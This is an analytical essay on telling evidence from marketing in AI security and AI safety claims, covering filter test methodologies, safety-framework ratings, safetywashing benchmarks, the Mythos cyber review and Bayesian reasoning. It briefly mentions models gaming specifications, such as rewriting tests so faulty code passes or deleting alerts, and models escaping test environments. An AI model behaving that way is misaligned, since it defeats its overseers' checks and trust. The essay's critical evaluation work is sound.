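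SecureIQLab funds the test and sells marketing rights to the results. A vendor can ask to withdraw after seeing its preliminary score, but only on the grounds that its product is outside the test's scope, that the product is not yet generally available, or that publication would not serve the public interest. The lab decides whether to allow this, and lists a product withdrawn at this stage as "Tested, not published". The public-interest ground is vague, but the label still discloses that the vendor took part.

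A product gets full marks for an attack it blocks and logs, 75% if it blocks without logging, and 25% if it logs the attack but lets it through. If every attack has equal weight, a product that logs every attack but blocks none would score 25%, the same as one that blocks and logs a quarter of the attacks and misses the rest. A buyer who mainly wants to prevent data theft should ask how many attacks the product blocked.

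SecureIQLab combines predefined test cases with manual attacks by red-teamers. If the red-teamers adapt to each product, as real attackers would, the products will face different attacks, and their scores may partly depend on how hard the red-teamers tried on each one. The lab could limit this by allowing the same number of hours and attempts for each product, and by reporting the results of the manual attacks and the predefined tests separately.

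AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) gives 20 July 2026 as the publication date for the results, and NSS Labs promised its own reports for later in the year. Neither lab appears to have published results for AI filters by early December.

Results for an older type of product suggest that independent tests of AI security products will be worth having. When SecureIQLab (2026) compared cloud firewalls from 12 vendors, the scores ranged from 36.3% to 98.5%. Buyers could hardly have guessed this gap from the vendors' own claims. They will still have to read past the advertising. Palo Alto Networks, for example, says on its website that it "dominates testing". SecureIQLab's *Bridging the Security Intelligence Gap* explains that the lab awards badges in four ranks, from "Leader" down to "Upcomer", so even the lowest badge sounds like praise.

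### Tests organised around the OWASP list

SecureIQLab based its scenarios on the 2025 edition of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications. A shared list makes results easier to understand and discourages a lab from testing only what is convenient. But buyers may assume that a product tested against the list protects them from everything on it. None of the 32 scenarios covers supply chain flaws, which ranked third in that edition. A filter that reads prompts and answers could do little about them.

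The test also excludes products that only protect agents or their MCP connections, so it will provide little evidence about defences against tool poisoning. OWASP's 2026 edition came out after the planned end of testing. Two entries in SecureIQLab's crosswalk were out of date from the start because they use names and numbers from the 2023 edition.

OWASP's categories are also broad enough to produce alarming statistics. According to Security Magazine's *AI Applications Contain Security Vulnerabilities, According to Report* (2026), BreachLock, which sells penetration testing (authorised attacks on customers' systems), reported that 100% of the AI applications it had tested contained flaws matching OWASP's list. The most common flaw, prompt injection, affected 28% of the applications. The 28% figure is more informative, because an application with a minor problem in just one of the ten broad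 categories counts towards the 100%.

### Critics who also sell testing

Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026) announces the "first independent" security rating of AI agents. Adversa AI is a security company, so even if it has no ties to the companies whose agents it ranks, it can gain customers by showing that agents are unsafe. Many of the best-informed critics of AI security products have a similar commercial interest.

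Gray Swan, which sells testing and protection for AI systems, warns buyers in *7 Deadly Signs of AI Security Snake Oil* (2026) about vendors who present coverage of OWASP and ATLAS categories as if it were protection. The paper ends with a pitch for the company's own services. It mainly argues that a system's risk depends on what the system can do. That is right regardless of Gray Swan's commercial interest, and Anthropic told NIST much the same about agents and chatbots. The paper also warns that a vendor that uses a model to invent attacks on the same model will share its blind spots, and that an agent can do damage without any attacker.

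Other parts of the post are weaker. Gray Swan dismisses supply-chain attacks as irrelevant to companies that rent a model from a provider, but these companies can still connect their agents to a poisoned tool. It also treats most traditional security rules as secondary, although one of them, least privilege, would reduce the risks the post describes.

Buyers can ask every vendor, including Gray Swan, who wrote the test attacks, whether the testers had the same tools and data as the buyer's agent, and how many harmless requests the product blocked. Gray Swan writes that more than 15,000 people attack models on its Arena platform and "haven't failed yet", which is evidence that models are vulnerable. But its post gives no detection or false-alarm rate for the company's own protection. Gray Swan's attack agent, Shade, also generates attacks automatically, so a buyer should ask which model it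 uses. A buyer with enough money could hire one company to protect its agent and another to attack it, so that neither company tests its own product.

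## How AI companies' safety reports raise the same problem for alignment

Security tests usually involve an attacker, but AI models can also misbehave without one. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. A misaligned model pursues other goals. For example, it might rewrite a test so that its faulty code passes.

Much of the public evidence about alignment comes from the companies that build the models. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card with its test results. Some companies also publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. Both are grey literature, as are the blog posts in which companies announce their research. The company chooses the tests, runs them and decides which results to publish. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) found that guidelines often ask developers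 to explain their security measures, but that the model cards it examined rarely explained them.

Many attempts to check these claims are also grey literature. Researchers argue about alignment in forum posts, and one of the most careful reviews of a company's claims in 2026 came out as a newsletter. Someone who read only journals would miss both the claims and the corrections, so absence from a journal is a poor way to tell marketing from evidence.

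### Alignment in security standards and law

Alignment became part of NIST's work on agent security in January 2026, when its request for comments listed three kinds of new risk. The first is that attackers can feed a model malicious data, and the second is that someone can plant a backdoor in it. The third is that a model nobody has tampered with may still "exhibit specification gaming or otherwise pursue misaligned objectives" and so threaten security. Specification gaming means satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose. For example, an agent told to reduce the number of open security alerts might delete them.

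Companies' claims about alignment can reach guidelines, contracts and audits by the same routes as claims about prompt injection. The White House accord calls for developers to monitor their models' alignment.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that two laws already rely on companies' own frameworks. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a company that promises to "consider" pausing a dangerous project is harder to fine than one that promises to pause it.

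### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Working at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks that twelve companies had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Their 65 criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. One researcher gave the initial scores for three of these four areas, another did so for the fourth, and two more reviewed the results. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises scored higher than statements about what a company "may" do.

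Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues then combined the best score any company had achieved on each criterion, which gave 54%. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for its risk committee of senior managers, and OpenAI scored 90% for its safety advisory group. A company that copied both would score 90% on each of those criteria.

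The 54% is probably somewhat too high as an estimate of what one company could reach, because it takes the highest of the twelve scores on each criterion. Suppose all twelve frameworks deserve 25% on one criterion, but the scorers read an ambiguous sentence generously and give one company 50%. The median stays at 25%, but the combined score uses the 50%. On 16 of the criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues point out that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

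They also warn that a company's documents may not reflect what it does. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. Other companies may do more than they write down. A company could also score well with a danger threshold set too high to catch anything, because the criteria cover whether a framework describes a process.

All twelve companies scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

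### Are the criteria themselves validated?

The criteria come from an earlier SaferAI proposal, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which adapted methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under this framework, a company first states the most risk it will accept. It then chooses a measurable warning sign, such as a model's score on a hacking test, and a level of protection it must reach if the sign appears. If it can't reach that level, it should pause.

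These methods have a long record in aviation, where the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Airlines fly so much that investigators would notice if the true rate were far higher. Campos and colleagues' example for AI is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If the true risk were 10%, five years without such an attack would have a probability of 59%:

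0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

If the true annual risk were 20%, twice the limit, a company would still have a 33% chance of going five years without an incident. Five years without one would therefore be weak evidence that the company had kept within its limit.

Stelling and colleagues call their criteria "aspirational" and do not test whether companies that meet them cause less harm. They write that raising scores could make AI substantially safer "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction", but a validation study would need to test that assumption. Their reviewers discussed the scores until few disagreements remained, which probably removed some mistakes but doesn't show how closely two people would agree if they scored the same framework separately.

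Other ratings rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which also considers companies' research and other documents, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI gave Meta 21%, one point more than Google DeepMind. The difference in scope may explain the disagreement, but a regulator who consulted only one of the ratings could misjudge Meta.

SaferAI also helped write the G42 framework, which came third. This is a milder form of the conflict of interest Cisco had when it filled in its own coverage table. SaferAI disclosed its role, gave G42 only 24%, and published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so anyone can dispute them.

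SaferAI's proposal has gained some official standing. The OECD lists it in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI as *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, and a visitor could easily mistake the listing for a test result. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributors from SaferAI, found no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of the most advanced models. It also found that companies' practices often depart from established risk management.

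### Safetywashing

Company reports also rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond how capable a model is. If they don't, a company could train a larger model and advertise its higher safety scores as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general abilities such as mathematics and reasoning. They used principal component analysis to combine each model's scores into one capability score, giving more weight to tests that separated the models well. This score captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. The correlation ranges from −100%,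 when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 100%, when they are the same.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people tend to prefer | 79% |
| Human jailbreaks | It resists tricks for getting harmful answers | −31% |
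| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

About half the safety benchmarks in the study were highly correlated with capability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the study, had helped create both ETHICS, which was highly correlated with capability, and WMDP, which was not.

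Ren and colleagues named public relations as one cause of safetywashing. They also blamed researchers who describe ordinary work as safety research to win grants, and readers who assume that anything from a well-known safety team is about safety. Academics and non-profits can therefore engage in safetywashing too.

The paper passed peer review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but some of the sharpest objections appeared in comments on the authors' forum post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*. One commenter argued that the correlations reflect the models in the sample more than the benchmarks. Newer models are usually more capable and have usually had more safety training, so capability and safety scores would rise together even if a benchmark measured safety perfectly. Someone could also lower a correlation by choosing models with unusual safety training. A co-author replied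 that the team did not claim the correlations would persist and saw them as a starting point.

Ren and colleagues also concluded that alignment theory is "counterproductive" as a guide to research, a claim that goes well beyond their evidence. They measured alignment with two benchmarks that track which answers people prefer. A high correlation may only mean that these benchmarks miss the failures alignment researchers worry about.

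Later work supports the commenter's concern about samples. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. They compared each model's accuracy on the harmless records with its score on a general-knowledge test. The correlation was 0.85 across their first nine models but 0.16 across 20.

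They also found a flaw in R-Judge's main score, known as F1. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time gets:

2 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.69

This score beats those of five of the 21 real models, all of which can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. A company could report such a score accurately and still mislead its customers.

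*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as "bias", often ranked the models quite differently. This may mean that some are faulty, or that "bias" covers several separate problems. When models were ranked by accuracy on BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, the order was closer to their ranking on a reasoning test than to their rankings on other bias tests. One BBQ question says that Maria and John go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model may get this wrong through prejudice or poor reasoning. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

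### Epoch AI's review of Claude Mythos

Claims about dangerous abilities are hard to check when few outsiders can use the model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, describing it as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own systems.

*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a post from the Washington think tank CSIS, repeated as fact the claim that Anthropic's Mythos model had found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. But in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus quoted someone who thought it "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model.

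In June the research group Epoch AI gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The report treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills and reaches a different conclusion about each.

The claim about exploiting flaws held up. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they were relying on results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or from benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a related OpenAI model, matched Mythos in third-party tests. Epoch AI's explanation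 covers the ordinary GPT-5.5, so it doesn't fully settle that comparison.

Epoch AI's review was only partly independent of the companies. One of its sources, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), had tested the model itself. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. But the review also used figures from Anthropic's and OpenAI's publications, and from XBOW, a security company whose benchmark Epoch AI could not examine in detail.

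Epoch AI could not determine how much better Mythos Preview was than older models at finding flaws. In May, the month after the model was announced, the number of serious flaws on record at 21 organisations was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations were also searching much harder. If the number of flaws found rises in proportion to spending, an older model with 3.6 times the budget would have produced the same increase.

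The maintainers of curl, a widely used piece of software, had already scanned their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. This suggests that earlier tools had already found most of what Mythos Preview could find there, though curl may be unusual because so many people had checked it. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage may be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. To measure any advantage in finding flaws, someone would have to give an older model and Mythos Preview the same code and budget.

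### The companies' case

Companies can reply that nobody else could write these reports. Only the developer can compare versions of a model during training, test it before anyone else has it, and see everything that goes wrong inside the company. Epoch AI's index would have had much less data without figures from system cards.

Company reports also come out faster than journal articles. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, two months after announcing its predecessor, Mythos Preview. A journal article about Mythos Preview would probably have appeared after Mythos 5 was in use. But fast publication leads people to repeat claims before anyone has checked them. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, made an explanatory video about Mythos within days of its announcement. He later wrote, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, that he was "50/50" on the question.

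Some companies also publish findings that make them look worse. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Mythos 5 that the model scored "only modestly above" Mythos Preview on skills such as exploiting flaws, although another leap would have been better publicity. It had also reported the cases in which its models got out of their test environments. Such admissions are more believable than praise because they go against the company's interest, as did Sophos's report that it had seen few entirely new attacks.

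A warning that a model is dangerous is harder to interpret. It may be sincere, and limiting access to Mythos Preview presumably cost Anthropic some sales. But by giving the warning, the company also tells customers and governments that it has the most powerful hacking model in the world. It could publish nearly the same announcement whether it was worried or wanted to impress them.

Companies also have a reasonable argument for keeping their frameworks flexible, since a fixed promise may prove unwise as researchers learn more. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexibility is useful when a framework mainly guides a company's own staff. Flexibility is a bigger problem when regulators rely on the document. An earlier Google DeepMind framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example of dangerous acceleration, but the next version referred only to "historical rates".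 Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for changes like this one. In February 2026, Anthropic made a larger retreat by dropping its promise to pause development unilaterally, but it published its reasons at length, so critics could respond to them.

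## How to tell evidence from marketing

Few readers can rerun the tests in a vendor's report or an AI company's system card, but they can usually find out what kind of evidence supports a claim and estimate how much it should change their minds. The six steps below apply equally to grey literature and journal articles. Doing them in order saves time, because readers can usually skip the later steps if a claim fails an early one.

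### State the claim and its kind

The first step is to write the claim as one sentence, including whom it covers and when. For example, "AI agents are under attack" is too vague to check, while "Last year, attackers stole data from at least 5% of companies that use AI agents for customer service" is either true or false.

Most claims in AI security are of four kinds, which need different evidence.

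| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Something can happen | A hidden instruction can make an agent leak a password | One demonstration that someone else can repeat |
| It is common | One company in 20 lost a password this way last year | A count from a representative sample, with a clear definition of the event |
| A product prevents it | A filter stops most of these leaks | A comparison with and without the filter, including its effect on harmless requests |
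| It matters most | Companies should fix this before anything else | The frequency, damage and cost of prevention for several risks |

Vendors often have good evidence for one kind of claim and use it to support another. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (Le, 2026), a review of 151 works, advises researchers to write down their intended conclusion before choosing a method, then rule out methods too weak to support it. A threat model, which sets out the ways someone could attack a system, supports only conclusions that begin "Under this model and these inputs". Many vendor taxonomies resemble threat models, so they can't show which attacks are common.

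### Trace it to its first source

Tracing citations back to whoever collected the data often recovers a caveat that later documents dropped, and sometimes shows that several documents depend on one source. When Le checked his references against public registries, one identifier led to a different paper, although the citation looked correct.

Accurate citations don't guarantee a sound method. Le started from an earlier summary of the field whose 49 references were all real. But the summary reported finding 400 studies, screening 200, excluding 150 of those and keeping the other 50. Apparently, nobody had rejected a study after reading it in full. Le thought this so unlikely that he treated the figures as unsupported.

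### Find the method and the denominator

A reader also needs to know what the researchers counted, out of how many, and over what period. The unit they counted can greatly change the result. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviews 18 studies of how security controls performed in real organisations. In a Microsoft study of individual accounts, multi-factor authentication cut the risk of a break-in by 99%. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared 11 controls across whole organisations, multi-factor authentication was associated with the smallest reduction in insurance claims.

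Both results could be right. Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts, each with a 1% chance of a break-in every year, and multi-factor authentication cuts this to 0.01%. If the company forgets 50 accounts, the chance of at least one break-in is still:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ × 0.9999⁹⁵⁰ ≈ 45%

Woods and Seymour suggest patchy use of the control and more capable attackers targeting Marsh's large clients as possible explanations. They also describe a study in which 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication doesn't restore locked files, so the companies that used it were probably better prepared in other ways.

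Even a result of zero should be reported with the number of tests. Suppose a system card reports no deception in 1,000 test conversations. A model that deceives users in 0.3% of conversations would have about a 5% chance of getting that result. At a million conversations a day, it would deceive users in about 3,000 of them.

### Ask whether the result could have gone against the publisher

Le tells researchers to decide in advance what observation would make them report failure, and writes that "a design that has no such observation is not an evaluation". Cisco's coverage table fails this test because Cisco both chose the rows and filled in the marks. Le found that most of the studies with the weakest support could only have come out one way, though he was the only person who classified them.

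It also helps to check whether the publisher promised before the test to release the result, or has released other results that hurt its sales.

### Look for independent repetition

A second study adds the most evidence when its data, methods and funding differ from those of the first. Several analyses in Woods and Seymour's review found that how quickly companies installed security updates was one of the best predictors of insurance claims. Two of these, by the security rating firms BitSight and SecurityScorecard, used separate scans of companies' networks. But both firms worked with the broker Marsh, so their analyses were only partly independent. A similar finding from Gallagher Re, a rival broker, therefore adds more than a third analysis with Marsh would have.

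Woods and Seymour list an affiliation with the cyber insurer Coalition, whose claims report is among the 18 studies they reviewed. Readers can still check their conclusion about updates against the studies by other companies.

### Decide how far to change one's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

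odds after = odds before × (chance of this evidence if true ÷ chance of this evidence if false)

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 30% chance that a defence works, meaning that it at least halves the number of successful attacks. The odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 0.429. The vendor then publishes a favourable report. The buyer thinks the vendor would be 95% likely to do so if the defence worked and 70% likely if it didn't:

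0.429 × (0.95 ÷ 0.70) ≈ 0.58

Odds of 0.58 are a probability of about 37%, so the report has barely changed the buyer's mind. Now suppose that the buyer sees an independent test instead. A defence that works would pass it 90% of the time, and one that doesn't would pass 10% of the time:

0.429 × (0.90 ÷ 0.10) ≈ 3.86

This raises the probability to about 79%.

The 70% figure doesn't assume that anyone lies. If a useless filter has a one-in-three chance of passing any single test, it has a 70% chance of passing at least one of three independent tests, and the vendor can publish only that result. Even if the buyer assumes 50% instead, the vendor's report raises the probability that the filter works to only 45%.

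Counting the same evidence twice can do more harm than a poor estimate. Three independent vendor reports of this quality would raise the probability from 30% to about 52%. If the second and third only cite the first, the probability should rise only to 37%, as it would with the first report alone.

All these percentages are guesses, and two careful buyers could choose different ones. The calculation is still useful because it makes them ask how likely the same report would be if the defence didn't work.

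### Existing checklists and their limits

Librarians and researchers already have tools for judging grey literature. Jess Tyndall's *AACODS Checklist* (2010) is one of the most popular, according to Imperial College London's *Using grey literature*. AACODS stands for authority, accuracy, coverage, objectivity, date and significance. Tyndall's questions include whether the author is a recognised expert, whether the document states its method and follows it, and whether the author's standpoint is clear. She also tells readers of second-hand material to consult the original.

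Tyndall's checklist has no question about who paid for the work, what the denominator was or whether anyone has repeated the result. A much-cited survey such as HiddenLayer's could do well on authority and significance, because Tyndall gives credit for citations and influence on other people's work.

*Guidelines for including grey literature and conducting multivocal literature reviews in software engineering* (Garousi et al., 2017) scores sources on 20 items. A vendor's white paper could lose the point for vested interests and still score 19. Another item is based on citations, links and social media shares, all of which a marketing department can increase. A third gives a full point to white papers and government reports but none to blog posts. Invariant Labs' post on tool poisoning would therefore get no points for its format, even though it includes attacks that readers could repeat.

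Garousi and colleagues tried the checklist on five documents about which software tests to automate. A consultancy's white paper scored 16 and a bachelor's thesis 12. All five got the point for having no vested interest, although a consultancy may well sell services in the area it writes about. The guidelines are for choosing sources for a literature review, and Garousi and colleagues advise adapting the items to the task. A buyer could make some items mandatory, so that a document with no stated method fails whatever it scores on the other items.

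*An Evidence Quality Assessment Model for Cyber Security Policymaking* (Hussain, Shaikh and colleagues, 2018) presents a simpler tool for British officials. It maps each piece of evidence by source type and credibility, which depends on both the method and the provider. The paper's interviews with 16 officials show the danger of relying on the provider. Officials discounted reports from the Russian company Kaspersky because of its reputation, although its technical work is well regarded. Suspicion of a company may be a good reason not to install its software, but it is a weaker reason to ignore an analysis that others can check.

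Reporting standards specify what researchers must disclose. Medical researchers have had them for decades. Le looked for standards suited to 11 kinds of security research and found none for five, including threat modelling and the evaluation of language models. He did not search systematically, so such standards may exist. Le also admits that his review omits the full search record his protocol requires.

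One standard partly fills the gap for language models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out what AI companies should report about tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Assessors give a report one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three reports published before it existed, to find where companies could explain their results better. A high score means readers have what they need to interpret a test, but the test itself may still be poor. Threat modelling probably needs a similar standard more urgently, since so many frameworks depend on it.

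### What medicine has measured

The best evidence on how sponsorship affects research comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) covers 75 papers and compares drug and medical device studies sponsored by the manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors.

| Outcome | Sponsored compared with other studies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results show that the product works | 1.27 times as often | 1.17 to 1.37 |
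| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 times as often | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, the first figure implies that about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would. That gap is a good reason to discount sponsored studies but not to ignore them. The third figure is a reason to read a sponsored study's results before its conclusions.

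Standard checks for bias did not explain the difference between sponsored drug studies and others. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most of the checks, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment). A company can run a careful trial and still favour its drug, for example by comparing it with a weak alternative. A security vendor can likewise favour its filter by comparing it with no filter.

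Industry-funded clinical trials probably still tend to favour their sponsors. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. Some of this difference may arise because companies pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work.

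The analogy between drug research and AI security fails in several ways. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that researchers can measure the effect of sponsorship because most trial reports declare their funding and trials in the same area are often similar enough to combine. The Cochrane review drew on comparisons of more than 8,000 trials. AI security has few independent tests to compare with vendors' tests, and no agreed outcome to measure. Drug companies must also run trials before they can sell a new drug, whereas anyone can sell a prompt-injection filter without testing it. Attackers can also study a filter and change their methods within days.

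Readers therefore can't use the 1.27 figure to correct for bias in vendors' reports on AI security. That bias could well be larger, because vendors face fewer rules about what they test and publish.

### Two invented documents

Suppose a buyer is comparing two prompt-injection filters and initially gives each a 30% chance of working, in the same sense as before. A vendor sells the first and has published a report on it. University researchers with nothing to sell developed the second and describe it in a peer-reviewed paper.

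| Step | Vendor's report | Academic paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The filter at least halves data theft from one type of email agent | The filter "solves" prompt injection |
| First source | The vendor's own test, with the full data | The researchers' own test, using attacks from a public collection |
| Method and denominator | Outside testers made 600 attempts, with the filter switched on for a random half. Successes fell from 126 of 300 to 45 of 300. The filter blocked 60 of 5,000 harmless emails | The filter caught 496 of 500 attacks. The researchers tried no harmless emails |
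| Could it have failed? | Yes, because the vendor published the plan and pass mark in advance | Hardly, because the researchers had tuned the filter on the same 500 attacks |
| Repetition | A university group's test cut successes from 80 of 200 to 36 of 200 | None, and the code is not public |
| Belief afterwards | 58%, or 85% with the repetition | 34% |

The buyer might guess that the vendor's reported result is 80% likely if the filter works and 25% likely if it doesn't, which gives a 58% chance that it works. Guesses of 80% and 20% for the university's repetition raise that chance to 85%. When researchers have tuned a filter on the answers, a useless one is nearly as likely to score 496 out of 500 as a good one. If the buyer guesses 95% and 80% for that score, the paper adds only four percentage points.

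The vendor's report still has weaknesses. The vendor's filter blocks 1.2% of harmless emails, which may be too many for a busy company, and the result applies to only one type of agent. Neither document shows that customers suffer fewer real thefts. But the vendor has provided much better evidence than the researchers, even though it has more to gain.

### Changes institutions could make

Buyers shouldn't each have to repeat this work for every control. The bodies that publish lists and guidelines could do much of it once and print the result next to each control. An entry might look like this:

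This entry recommends filtering incoming documents for hidden instructions. Its evidence is graded C and consists of one vendor's test on email agents, dated March 2026. The entry is due for review by March 2027. Two of the entry's five authors work for companies that sell filters.

A simple scale would be enough to rate the evidence for a security control. Grade A could mean that similar organisations had fewer incidents with the control than without it, grade B that the control had passed an attack test and independent testers had repeated the result, grade C that it had passed only one independent test or the vendor's own, and grade D that it rested on reasoning or experience. The GRADE system for medical guidelines rates evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation, an approach that would suit AI security too. Limiting what an agent can access might deserve a strong recommendation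 despite modest evidence, because it often costs little and it is clear why it should work.

Indiana University's cybersecurity research centre (CACR) set some precedent when it built an assessment programme for the state's local governments. *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls* explains that the centre's staff analysed whatever systematic studies they could find, because no ready-made standard suited the whole job. Woods and Seymour's work suggests that a grade should also describe how organisations applied the control. A single grade for multi-factor authentication would hide the difference between the Microsoft and Marsh results.

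Authors should disclose which recommendations could benefit each of them. Gekker and colleagues did this for one author whose start-up sells tools for monitoring agents, by naming the chapter and the recommendations that match its products. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that five of the 17 people who wrote an article calling for evidence-based AI policy had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. A note later added to the article stated that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Disclosure alone won't remove bias, since most medical trials declare their funding and sponsored ones still favour the sponsor.

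Registered test plans would make vendors' reports more informative. Before a test, the vendor would file a plan with an outside body, giving the product version, the number and source of the attacks, the pass mark and a publication date. The attacks could stay secret until after the test. In the earlier example, limiting the vendor to one test instead of three would cut the chance of a favourable report on a useless filter from 70% to 33%. If a filter that works still passed 95% of the time, a favourable report would raise the buyer's confidence that the filter works from 30% to about 55%, instead of 37%. A vendor could still register an easy test, so the outside body should publish the plan for others to criticise.

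Evidence should also have an expiry date. Woods and Seymour left out studies from before 2017 because attackers' methods had changed. AI models and attacks change much faster, so a year may be a reasonable limit for a laboratory test. After that, the control could stay on the list with the label "evidence out of date" until someone repeats the test. Forced password changes went untested for 25 years, and a similar rule might have prompted someone to test them sooner.

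The hardest change would be to collect incident reports along with the totals needed to calculate rates. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked incident sharing second in importance among all priorities for AI security, but incident counts alone can mislead. If 12 of the 400 companies that use a control report a theft, and 30 of the 2,000 that don't use it do too, the companies with the control report fewer thefts but at twice the rate (3% versus 1.5%). Reports should also include the number of agents in use, what the company could detect, and the number of attempts it saw. OWASP would need this information to interpret its own incident records.

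Companies are unlikely to volunteer this information. Casper and colleagues point out that lawyers commonly advise companies against putting dangers in writing, because the documents could be used against them in court. A company that reports honestly also looks worse than a rival that reports nothing. Regulators or insurers would probably have to require every company to report.

### When waiting for evidence does harm

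Casper and colleagues argue that demands for evidence can delay rules that society needs, which is the strongest reason to be careful with these proposals. For years, tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research while the harm continued. AI companies carry out or fund much of the research on AI, so evidence may be scarcest where it would hurt them most. A clean record can also give false comfort. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

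Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about the process they follow, such as registering models, assessing risks and reporting incidents. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone the first kind. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt the second kind, because process rules produce the missing evidence and usually cost less. Their 15 proposals include independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

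This is a good argument for requiring incident reports and disclosures now. It gives less support to the controls in security frameworks, many of which tell companies exactly what to install. Commercial interests also differ, since a developer facing regulation may gain from delay, as tobacco companies did, while a vendor whose product would become mandatory gains from quick adoption. Either may appeal to evidence or urgency when it suits them.

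The amount of evidence a company needs before adopting a control should depend on the cost of being wrong. Suppose a control would save the company $100,000 a year if it works and nothing if it doesn't. With a 30% chance that it works, the expected saving is $30,000 a year. The control is then worth adopting while someone tests it if it costs $20,000 a year, but not if it costs $60,000. If an independent test raised the probability to 79%, the expected saving would be $79,000, and the control would be worth adopting even at $60,000.

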